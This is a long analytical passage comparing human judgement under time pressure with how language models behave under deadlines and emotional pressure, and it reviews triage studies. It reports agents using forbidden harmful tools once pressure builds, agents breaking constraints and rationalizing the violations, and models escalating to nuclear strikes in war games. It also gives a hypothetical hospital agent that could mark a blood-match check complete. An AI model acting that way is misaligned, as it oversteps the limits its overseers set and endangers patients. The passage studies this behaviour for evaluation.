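Doctors can partly compensate for this. The review of clinical reasoning describes interviews with 21 general practitioners who worked out of hours and called it "firefighting". They dealt with the immediate problem, stopped collecting information, and made sure the patient had a reliable safety net. A doctor working this way may name the wrong disease and still do the right thing, but an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would not measure that. Interruptions may also do less harm than expected.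 Three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no clear harm, although the last, which added time pressure, had only 30 residents.

### When more time does not help

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested whether hurrying makes people's judgement worse and slowing down makes it better. They gave 1,706 people twelve problems about probability and statistics that have intuitive but wrong answers. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks people to rank several statements about her by probability. Many rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

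People told to give the first answer that came to mind got 52.2 per cent right. Those who worked at their own pace got 58.9 per cent, and those told to reflect deeply got 61.6 per cent. Rushing lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points compared with working at one's own pace, while reflecting deeply raised it by only 2.7, a gain that was statistically significant in some analyses but not others. Those who worked at their own pace were apparently already taking most of the time they could use.

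Lawson and colleagues found that telling people to slow down helped those who knew the rule a problem called for no more than it helped the others, although slow thinking should help only people who know the rule. They had tested this knowledge at least a day earlier with plainer questions, such as whether Sally's car is more likely to be green or to be green with Bluetooth speakers. Among people working at their own pace, those who missed both plain questions about a rule solved 26.5 per cent of the harder problems that depended on it, while those who got both right solved 68.5 per cent. There was weak evidence that rushing hurt people who knew the rule more than it hurt the others (p = 0.08), perhaps because they had more to lose.

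So the experiment supports the idea only in part. A person who lacks the rule will probably do badly at any speed, but someone who knows it may not recall it even after more thought. Other evidence fits this. Lawson and colleagues describe a study in Nairobi in which Enke and colleagues offered people about a month's salary for correct answers. The participants took much longer but did little better on five of the six tasks. In the Saudi null experiment, residents spent nearly twice as long on complex cases as on straightforward ones and still got most of the complex ones wrong. Only one of the 37 correctly diagnosed a case of septic shock from pneumonia.

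Even professional decision-makers with no deadline make intuitive errors. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges in Florida a test of three questions, each with an intuitive answer that is wrong. One question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents. Of the 252 judges who completed the test, 181 got this question wrong, and 175 of those said ten cents. Judges who said ten cents guessed on average that 91 per cent of their colleagues would get it right, while judges who answered correctly guessed 65 per cent. The 252 judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 overall, slightly below a sample of Harvard students.

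The same happened with legal problems. Guthrie and colleagues asked judges what damages they would award a man who had lost an arm in a road accident. Judges who read that his lawyer had asked for "a significant monetary payment" at an earlier settlement conference awarded $808,000 on average. Those who read that the lawyer had demanded $10 million awarded an average of $2.21 million, although the demand was no evidence of how badly the man was hurt.

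In another problem, a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured one barrel in 1,000 negligently. A negligently secured barrel had a 90 per cent chance of breaking loose, compared with 1 per cent for a safely secured one. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 would be negligently secured and 90 of those would fall, but so would 999 of the safely secured ones. The chance that negligence caused the accident is therefore 90 in 1,089, or about 8 per cent. About 40 per cent of the judges chose the right range, and about as many chose a range above 75 per cent. Fewer than 20 per cent of doctors correctly answered a nearly identical medical problem.

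These judges could sometimes resist a misleading intuition. Finding drugs in a car can make the search seem more justified than it was. Yet 27.7 per cent of the judges who learned that a search had found drugs and a murder weapon thought the police officer had sufficient grounds for it, while 23.9 per cent of those who had to rule on the search in advance approved it. The difference was not statistically significant. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the complex rules about searches prompted the judges to think the question through.

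Because the judges were not in a hurry, we cannot infer from their mistakes how much worse they would do under a deadline. But since they made mistakes even without time pressure, the unhurried professional is a lower standard for a machine to meet than one might suppose.

### Moral dilemmas and stress

Choosing who gets a kidney is partly a moral question, and experiments on moral dilemmas have produced conflicting results. Greene and others have argued that people's first, emotional reaction to killing one person to save several is to refuse, and that overriding this reaction by counting lives takes time and effort. If so, hurry should produce more refusals. Suter and Hertwig (2011) report two supporting experiments in *Time and Moral Judgment*. They limited people's time in one and told people to answer quickly in the other. Faster answers were more often refusals, but only in dilemmas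 where saving the many required a severe violation against an innocent person.

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, found no such effect in a much larger study. More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States answered four dilemmas of the runaway-trolley kind and chose how much money to give to charity. Some had to decide quickly, and others while keeping something else in mind. Neither condition changed their moral judgements or generosity. Lawson and colleagues mention a related meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which Rand (2019) found that fast and slow thinking changed how often people cooperated in economic games by only about 2 to 3 percentage points.

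The larger study deserves more weight, so hurry probably has little effect on most such judgements. It may still matter in the most wrenching dilemmas, where Suter and Hertwig found their effect. A null result is also less reassuring here than in diagnosis, because people may give much the same answer whether they hurry or not, and that answer may still be far from their considered judgement. Participants who took their time in these experiments had only seconds or minutes to think, and they received no new facts and had no chance to discuss the question.

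On average, stress makes decisions slightly worse. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 datasets with 1,829 participants. Experimenters put some participants under stress, for example by making them give a speech in front of judges, and then compared their choices in gambles and other uncertain situations with those of unstressed participants. Stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more eagerly and decided worse overall by 0.17 standard deviations. The average stressed person therefore did worse than about 57 per cent of unstressed people, rather than the 50 per cent expected if stress had no effect. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where chasing risky rewards was a mistake and 0.01 in other tasks.

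These numbers may not hold in an emergency room. No ethics board would let researchers convince volunteers that their child is dying, so the experiments use milder stressors such as embarrassment and ice water. Real grief or terror may do far more damage. The averages also cover general stress, whereas anger at a particular patient can bias one decision without affecting the rest of a doctor's work. A doctor who wrongly blames a patient for a crash, for example, may misread that patient's scan but read the others correctly.

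### Experts who decide well at speed

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions outside the laboratory, came to a much more favourable view of hurried judgement. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced firefighting commanders about 156 decisions, many made within seconds. The commanders usually considered only one option, though Klein had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of an action that normally works, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only if that failed.

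In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant and his crew were hosing a kitchen fire, but it did not die down as it should have. The living room was hotter than he expected and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. If he had waited until he could justify the order, the crew might have died.

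Klein's evidence shows how experienced commanders decide under time pressure, but not how reliable they are. As with the surgical nurse's alarm, there is no count of how often their hunches were wrong, and a commander whose hunches were bad enough may have died before being interviewed.

Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the errors of intuition, worked with Klein for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that an expert's quick intuition can be trusted under two conditions. She must work in a regular environment, where the signs she can observe are reliably connected with what happens next, and she must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those connections. Her confidence is not a substitute for either condition, since people can be confident and wrong, as the judges who answered ten cents were.

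An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. A poker player can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and he can learn them. Chess meets both conditions, which may be why Kaplan could play so well at five seconds a move. Picking individual stocks and forecasting politics many years ahead don't meet them, because the available signs are too poor a guide to the outcome, and decades of practice won't help. Kahneman and Klein add that where the signs are real but weak, simple statistical formulas often beat experts, since a formula weighs each sign the same way every time.

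Hospital staff quickly learn the results of some decisions but may never learn the results of others. An anaesthetist sees within seconds how a patient's blood pressure responds to a drug, and after some years she can probably trust her sense that something is wrong. A triage nurse who sends home a man with chest pain may never hear that he died in another hospital two days later, so twenty years of such decisions could make her more confident but not much more accurate.

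The surgeon who allocates the kidney gets even less feedback. He learns whether the kidney worked in the patient he chose, but not how it would have done in the others. If he passed over someone because he liked another patient more, he won't learn that from any later result. A machine therefore has no single level of human performance to beat. A veteran who recognises a collapsed lung may decide in ten seconds without losing accuracy, while a resident with a moderately puzzling case may make a third more mistakes when rushed. We don't know how much worse the surgeon's moral judgement is at 3 a.m. than at noon, because nobody has a reliable measure of it.

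## How language models behave under deadlines and emotional pressure

Although language models don't need sleep or have a pulse that can race, time pressure can still make their decisions worse. They can lose accuracy when they get less computing time, and in some experiments they broke rules or acted more drastically when they had a deadline to meet. These effects have different causes, so a faster computer may fix the loss of accuracy without changing how models respond to deadlines.

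### Less computing time, or only words about time

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, each of which takes time to compute. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. If a hospital needs the reply within seconds, the program has to cut this working short, much as a nurse in a hurry checks fewer signs before deciding.

A simple way to use extra computing time is to have a program answer the same yes-or-no question many times and go with the majority. Suppose each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five answers is then right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 answers is right 85 per cent of the time. A hospital with time for only one answer loses 25 percentage points of accuracy compared with one that has time for 25.

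A deadline reduces accuracy very little if the program nearly always gets the question right. If each answer has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 25 answers is right just 15 per cent of the time, so the program does better when it has time for only one. Reasoning models use their time in more complicated ways than voting, but they too benefit from more of it only if their reasoning tends to lead towards the right answer. As with people, extra time helps most with questions of medium difficulty.

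How often a program's speed becomes a problem depends on the equipment. Suppose a program writes 100 tokens a second and needs 6,000 to compare the charts of six patients waiting for a kidney. The comparison takes one minute, and the surgeon has a few minutes to decide. But if the program needs a minute to assess each casualty of a pileup, and the hospital's computer can handle only one at a time, the fortieth casualty waits forty minutes for an assessment, and the program is under time pressure just as the staff are.

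A deadline stated in a prompt, such as "you have two minutes", can change a language model's answer even though it doesn't change how fast the model runs. The model's output depends on all the text it is given, so it may write a shorter answer, leave out a check or recommend something else.

An answer that changes under a deadline isn't necessarily worse. If the operating theatre must be ready in ten minutes, a scan that takes an hour is useless, and a program that still recommends it has failed to account for the deadline. To find out whether a deadline makes a program's answers worse, a tester has to know what a good answer would be under that deadline, not just whether the answer changed.

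Most of the recent experiments concern agents, programs that carry out a task in steps using tools such as databases or booking systems. An agent can run out of steps even if it has plenty of computing time for each one.

### When the safe route keeps failing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models as agents under six kinds of pressure. Each scenario gave the model a job in an imaginary workplace, a task, and two tools that were each described as able to complete it. One tool was safe, while the instructions forbade the other, dangerous one by name and described the harm it would do. The 979 scenarios concerned computer security, biology, chemistry and programs that spread themselves. All the tools were simulated, so no model could do real damage.

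Whenever a model used the safe tool correctly, the tool returned an error, and the model learned that the fault was elsewhere in the system. The model had up to twelve turns to try again, give up or use the forbidden tool. Then a message added pressure, and another round of up to twelve turns began. There were twelve such messages, each more pressing than the last, and their senders ranged from automated systems to senior executives. The model failed the scenario if it used the forbidden tool even once.

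The messages about time moved a deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour away. They also described growing losses from delay and increasingly close monitoring, so time was not the only pressure on the model. The other kinds of pressure involved money, scarce resources, threats to restrict or replace the model, offers of more influence, and hints that nobody was checking.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any pressure message and in 46.9 per cent by the end of the messages. The rate under time pressure was 46.4 per cent, near the middle of the range of 42.8 to 49.0 per cent for the six kinds of pressure. A deadline was apparently no more dangerous than the prospect of losing money. Rates varied far more between models than between kinds of pressure.

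| Model | Before any pressure message | After the messages, all six kinds | After the messages, time only | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 3.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 38 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.7 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 3.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 | over 99 |

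The last column is a rough check on how much of the increase came from pressure. A model had only one round in which to use the forbidden tool before the first message, but up to 13 by the end. If the probability of using it in any round is *q*, and the messages make no difference, the probability of using it at least once in 13 rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^13. For GPT-4o, *q* is 0.047, which gives about 47 per cent, almost exactly the observed rate.

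Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly did worse than this formula predicts. The messages may still have affected the others, because a model that has refused in one round will probably refuse in the next, and so the formula exaggerates the effect of repetition. But we can't attribute the whole increase to pressure. A cleaner experiment would compare the pressing messages with the same number of neutral reminders, after the same number of errors.

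Sehwag and colleagues point out that models often used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message, as in more than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's uses. This suggests that the messages mattered, but GPT-4o had given up in about half of its rounds, and any message would then have made it resume.

Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4 per cent of scenarios before the first message, and in roughly another 27 per cent right after it. The first message was the mildest of the twelve, so this model's behaviour changed without an emergency, perhaps only because it was asked a second time to finish the job.

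The tool's name could matter more than the pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 7.8 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 15.8 per cent with it. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name, the figure under pressure rose to 59.3 per cent, although the instructions still forbade the tool and described the same consequences. Across the twelve models, harmless-sounding names raised the average under pressure from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent.

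Suppose a hospital's AI agent is preparing a kidney transplant, and the system that confirms the patient's blood match keeps returning errors. The agent could tell the staff that it cannot confirm the match, or it could use a function that marks the check as complete. These results suggest that some models might well use the function, and might do so more often if it were called "fast-track approval" rather than "skip blood match".

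A tester has to watch what an agent does, because asking it beforehand would not reveal the danger. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they could use the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99 per cent of cases, but some of them then used the tools in most scenarios.

These results count against the idea that machines are immune to pressure, but they don't establish that machines are worse than people, because the scenarios had no human participants. A technician might also use the forbidden system if the approved one had failed dozens of times and executives were demanding results. The experiment also measured obedience to a rule, which is only part of deciding well, since a model could follow every rule and still choose the wrong patient.

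All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to any particular model now in use. Users' general ratings of the twelve models were almost unrelated to how often the models used the forbidden tool (a correlation of about 0.10), so one cannot assume that better models resist pressure better.

### Pressure that comes from the task

*PropensityBench* put agents under pressure by sending them messages. Jiang and Tang (2026) argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that pressure can also build up without anyone mentioning it, when an agent runs short of time, money or working tools and can no longer finish its task within the rules. They call this agentic pressure and describe it as a property of the agent's situation, not a psychological state of the model.

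In a first experiment, Jiang and Tang had agents plan journeys within limits such as a budget and rules about rooms. Such tests normally take 10 to 20 steps. One version took more than 50, and in another the tools occasionally returned errors. Both changes led the agents to violate more limits, and violations of explicit requirements such as the budget increased more than violations of common-sense ones.

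Nobody had threatened these agents or told them to hurry. They may have lost track of the requirements in a long record full of errors. This adds to the doubt about *PropensityBench*, where each new pressure message also came after a longer record with more errors.

In the main experiments, a rule conflicted with a goal. For example, an agent might have to get a traveller somewhere by a deadline that only a flight could meet, while a rule forbade flights. The right response to an impossible request was to refuse and explain why.

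In *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) report experiments of this kind with an added medical scenario. GPT-4o satisfied 71.1 per cent of the rules under low pressure and 54.5 per cent under high pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell by 22.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60.9 to 69.0 per cent, which they interpret as a sign that it gave up safety to reach its goals. But they also counted justified refusals as successes, so the rise may partly reflect more refusals rather than more tasks completed by breaking rules.

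They also offer a simple model of how pressure leads to a violation. Let *W* be the work an agent still has to do, *r* the time or number of steps it has left, and *M* a multiplier for the urgency of the user's words, which is never below 1. The pressure *P* rises with (*W*/*r*) × *M*. The agent weighs its chance of failing, multiplied by *P*, against a fixed penalty λ for breaking a rule. It follows that the agent will break the rule if

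*P* × (chance of failing within the rules − chance of failing by breaking them) > λ.

Suppose *P* is 3 and λ is 2. If a shortcut cuts the chance of failure from 90 to 10 per cent, the result is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which exceeds λ, so the agent takes it. If the shortcut only cuts the chance to 40 per cent, the result is 1.5 and the agent keeps to the rule. On this model, a hospital could make its agent safer by reducing the pressure or by removing useful shortcuts. Giving the agent a legitimate way out, such as handing an impossible task to a person and counting that as success, would also help.

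Jiang and colleagues claim that pressure grows without limit as time runs out, even if nothing goes wrong, so agents will inevitably drift away from their rules. That doesn't follow from their formula. An agent with four steps of work and ten steps left has a ratio of work to time of 0.4. After three successful steps, it has one step of work and seven steps left, so the ratio falls to about 0.14. The ratio rises only if the agent had too little time from the start or if errors add to its work. Time pressure means something similar for a surgeon. As Jiang and colleagues say, the equations are a way of thinking about agents. Nobody can use them to calculate what a given model will do.

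The paper's most troubling claim is that more capable models are better at rationalising their violations. On a 0-to-5 scale of how strongly an agent did this, GPT-4o scored 4.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 1.6. GPT-4o's score rose slightly, to 4.8, when it had to criticise its own plan before acting. If this result holds up, telling a model to double-check its plan may not make it safe under time pressure.

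However, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and a difference of 0.2 may mean little. The score describes the agents' excuses, not how often they broke the rules. In *PropensityBench*, Qwen 3 8B used the forbidden tool in 75.2 per cent of scenarios, while the far more capable o3 did so in 10.5 per cent. This gives little reason to think that weaker models are safer.

The two papers come from the same group and use much the same experiments, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

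### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played against each of the others six times and against a copy of itself once.

Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced their intended action and then chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from the one announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. The player who took the more drastic action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

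Nine open-ended games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the player with more territory won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median value of its most drastic action per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games to 900 (between threatening major cities and a final warning before an all-out strike) in games with a deadline.

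GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, though two of its games ended that way. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more drastic one. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, with the deadline at turn 20, it chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war itself, and it did so once.

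The deadlines may not be the only reason the models became more dangerous, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and the players were told that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy wanted to overthrow their government. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, and did not threaten anyone's survival in the same way. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

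The best evidence for the effect of deadlines comes from a scenario about a dispute over mining rights, which had a limit of 15 turns and no threat of invasion or destruction. GPT-5.2 played it twice and used nuclear weapons both times, with its most drastic actions scoring from 450 to 725. In the open-ended games, its most drastic actions scored from 125 to 450. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were few games and the scenarios still differed slightly.

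Even if the deadline was the cause, GPT-5.2 did not necessarily judge worse. A player who is behind in an open-ended game can hope to recover later, but a deadline removes that chance, so a competent player changes tactics near the end. In a game that rewards escalation, that means escalating. Judged by its results in the game, GPT-5.2 decided better with a deadline, though anyone whose first concern is to avoid nuclear war will think it decided far worse.

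A hospital could create the same conflict unintentionally. If it tells a triage program to clear the waiting room by midnight, then at 11:50 the program may start sending home people it would have kept at nine. The target rewards this, so the fault lies mainly with whoever set it.

Deadlines did not reduce any model's computing time in these games. The models went through the same stages of assessment and prediction on every turn, so a faster computer would not have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "the existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but writing about this danger did not prevent it.

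The deadline affected the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4's most drastic actions were typically around 850 with or without one, but it won all six of its open-ended games against other models and only two of six with a deadline. In one twelve-turn game, it was close to total victory on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

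A hospital that tests a program only during quiet periods could make the same mistake Claude did, because a program that is calm without a deadline may behave differently under one. Payne therefore recommends testing models with and without time limits. We can't tell from his games how a language model would behave in a hospital, where the rules don't reward escalation and the people are real.

Payne's games had no human players, but he mentions an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The 2024 study used older models, and models may behave differently in a crisis over territory than in a choice between two patients.

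### Emotional wording and the absence of fear

Jiang and Tang treat a user's emotions as a source of pressure, whether the user pleads, threatens or asserts authority. Such words don't change the task, but they may make refusing or taking time seem to have worse consequences. Jiang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Li and colleagues as evidence that urgent or authoritative wording can bias a model's decisions. Their own experiments combine urgent wording with impossible tasks, so they can't show how much the wording contributes.

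A tester could check whether tone affects a triage program's decisions by changing only the tone of a message. One message might read "Please, please help, my son won't wake up", and another "My son is unconscious and I can't wake him". Both report the same emergency, so the program should give them the same priority. If the priorities differ, tone has distorted the decision.

But a program shouldn't ignore tone altogether. If a man who wrote clearly ten minutes ago now sends confused fragments, the change may be a symptom. A good triage program has to respond to signs of the patient's condition, like the nurse who noticed that her patient's colour was wrong, and disregard irrelevant ones, such as how politely or desperately a relative asks.

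None of this depends on whether the program feels anything. Jiang and colleagues call one term in their equations the "anxiety of failure", but it is only the pressure multiplied by the estimated chance of failing. Language models learn from text written by people, much of it by people who were frightened or in a hurry, so they could reproduce some of these people's ways of deciding without sharing their feelings.

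This weakens the argument that machines are safer because they have no emotions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg may be right that a machine without emotions will never be misled by its own, but the user's emotions might still mislead it. A model's statement that it is "under terrible pressure" does not show that it suffers, or even that its next decision will be worse.

Payne raises the opposite possibility, that models decide worse because they lack fear. He thinks intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the taboo on nuclear weapons may rest partly on horror at their effects. In 95 per cent of his games at least one side used a nuclear weapon, and the models mostly discussed this as a matter of tactics. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions to the enemy, even when it was losing.

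This is weak evidence for the view that emotions carry information about what matters, because the rules rewarded escalation and nobody would have died. GPT-5.2 also showed some restraint without any sign of fear. Even in its most drastic moves, it tried to limit strikes to military targets and stopped short of all-out war. Payne suspects that its training produced this restraint, though he can't confirm it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, training might restrain models in some of the ways fear restrains people, but it did not keep GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons in these games.

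Jiang and Tang propose to protect agents by keeping signs of pressure away from the part of the system that makes decisions. In a hospital, one program could read the frantic messages and pass on only the medical facts, and a second program could then rank the patients. They describe the idea as preliminary. One obvious difficulty is that the first program has to remove the panic but keep the deadline. If the second program doesn't receive the information that the operating theatre is free for only ten more minutes, it may well recommend an hour-long scan.

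## Automated decisions in medical emergencies and personal crises

Medical emergencies provide better evidence about the objection than simulated wars and workplaces do, because the danger is real and doctors can often find out afterwards how ill someone was. A program that advises patients or call handlers can miss an emergency, for example by telling a woman with a heart attack to see her doctor next week, or raise a false alarm, for example by sending a man with a sore throat to the emergency room. Missed emergencies can kill, while false alarms mostly waste time and money, although they also delay treatment for seriously ill patients when they fill the waiting room.

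### Missed emergencies in written cases

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers the public's health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They described 30 medical situations, each once with symptoms alone and once with added findings such as blood test results. Each of these 60 cases had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex and details such as a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to advise the patient to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the right answers using clinical guidelines.

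Half of the cases had only one right answer. Among these, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6 per cent), each time advising a visit to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also gave needlessly urgent advice in 83 of the 128 cases (64.8 per cent) where the patient could have stayed at home, though it sent none of these patients to the emergency department. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency, giving the right advice to 93.0 per cent of patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9 per cent of those who needed one within two days.

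The 64 emergencies were versions of just four cases, covering two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health mentioned the man's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, it missed none of 128 emergencies.

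Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the reported error rate depends on the format of the test. They gave the plainest version of each of the four emergency cases to six other language models. With the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D and ruled out questions, the models missed 17 per cent. They missed 50 per cent when a patient described the same facts in ordinary language and they could answer freely, and 21 per cent when they had to answer that same message with a letter.

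Many of the free answers that counted as misses told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar test was high or couldn't be done. The two language models that scored the answers recorded this advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours, but a physician who checked two such answers considered both safe. The physician also doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer for the asthma patient.

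So 52 per cent is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that its answers were harmless. Free-text answers also leave part of the decision to the patient. Across all 60 cases, about 60 per cent of these answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. A calm adult with a glucose meter can do that, but someone who is confused by ketoacidosis, or alone with a child who is struggling to breathe, may not be able to.

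Some programs miss fewer emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a program for physicians. OpenEvidence missed 12.5 per cent of the emergencies and gave needlessly urgent advice to 68.0 per cent of the patients who could have stayed at home. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on questions about respiratory problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 4.7 per cent of answers and too urgent in 5.3 per cent. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3 and 7.3 per cent. In each chatbot's 50 answers about high-risk patients, the share that was not urgent enough rose to 8 per cent for ChatGPT-5.5 and 22 per cent for Grok 4.1.

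These figures show that programs differ, but not how well a person would have done. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating their emergency patients, but they did not test any clinicians under pressure.

### How overall accuracy hides missed emergencies

The table applies ChatGPT Health's accuracy at each level of urgency to a hypothetical mix of 1,000 people who ask a chatbot for advice, 20 of whom have an emergency.

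| Right advice | People | Share advised correctly | People advised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 100 | 35.2% | 35 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 600 | 93.0% | 558 |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 280 | 76.9% | 215 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 20 | 48.4% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 82% | 818 |

The program is 82 per cent accurate overall but misses half of the 20 emergencies. Overall accuracy barely depends on how many emergencies it catches: it would be 81 per cent if the program missed all 20 and 83 per cent if it caught them all.

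A more cautious program might catch 18 of the 20 emergencies but needlessly send another 60 people to the emergency department, all of whom the first program advised correctly. Its overall accuracy would be only 77 per cent, but it would miss two emergencies instead of ten. The hospital would handle seven and a half extra needless visits for each extra emergency caught, which is probably worthwhile.

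How cautious a program should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency, and suppose that missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. The program should then send the patient to the emergency department if *p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, which is equivalent to *p* > 1/(*k* + 1). If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad, the program should send anyone whose chance of having one is above 2 per cent. A program that picks the more likely answer treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and would send only patients whose chance is above 50 per cent. Choosing *k* is a moral judgement, but a hospital can make it in advance.

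Rare emergencies cause a similar problem when a program learns. If it learns by reducing its average error, getting 20 emergencies right reduces that error much less than getting the other 980 cases right. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the least and most urgent cases may be scarce in ChatGPT Health's training data, and one of their reviewers makes a similar suggestion in the published *Peer Review File*. This is still a hypothesis, and rarity can't be the whole explanation. Meningitis is also rare, but ChatGPT Health caught every case, perhaps because medical texts describe it so often. A slowly worsening asthma attack may be harder to judge because the danger lies in how it will progress.

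### A reasoning model and physicians with the same records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two experienced physicians. The model and the physicians listed likely diagnoses for 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, based on what the patients' records contained at three points. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

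| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| When the emergency physician saw the patient | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The lead o1 held over the better physician was largest at triage, the most urgent stage, at about 12 percentage points, and had shrunk to under 3 points by admission. The model apparently made better use of limited information. This is evidence against the claim that machines are least reliable at the most urgent moments.

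The physicians, however, were giving second opinions on written records rather than treating the patients, so the study does not show how either they or o1 would perform under a deadline. Hurrying might have made the physicians less effective, but at the bedside they could have seen and heard the patients.

The scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues explain that a list gets full marks if it contains the exact diagnosis. The scale doesn't count the scans and blood tests that a hospital might order because of the wrong diagnoses on that list. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, included a median of 92 per cent of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than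 physicians included.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that nobody analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors fell mostly on elderly people or those who speak little English, a high average would be misleading, much as the 82 per cent above is. Brodeur and colleagues accept that emergency staff often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how soon to treat someone and where to send them.

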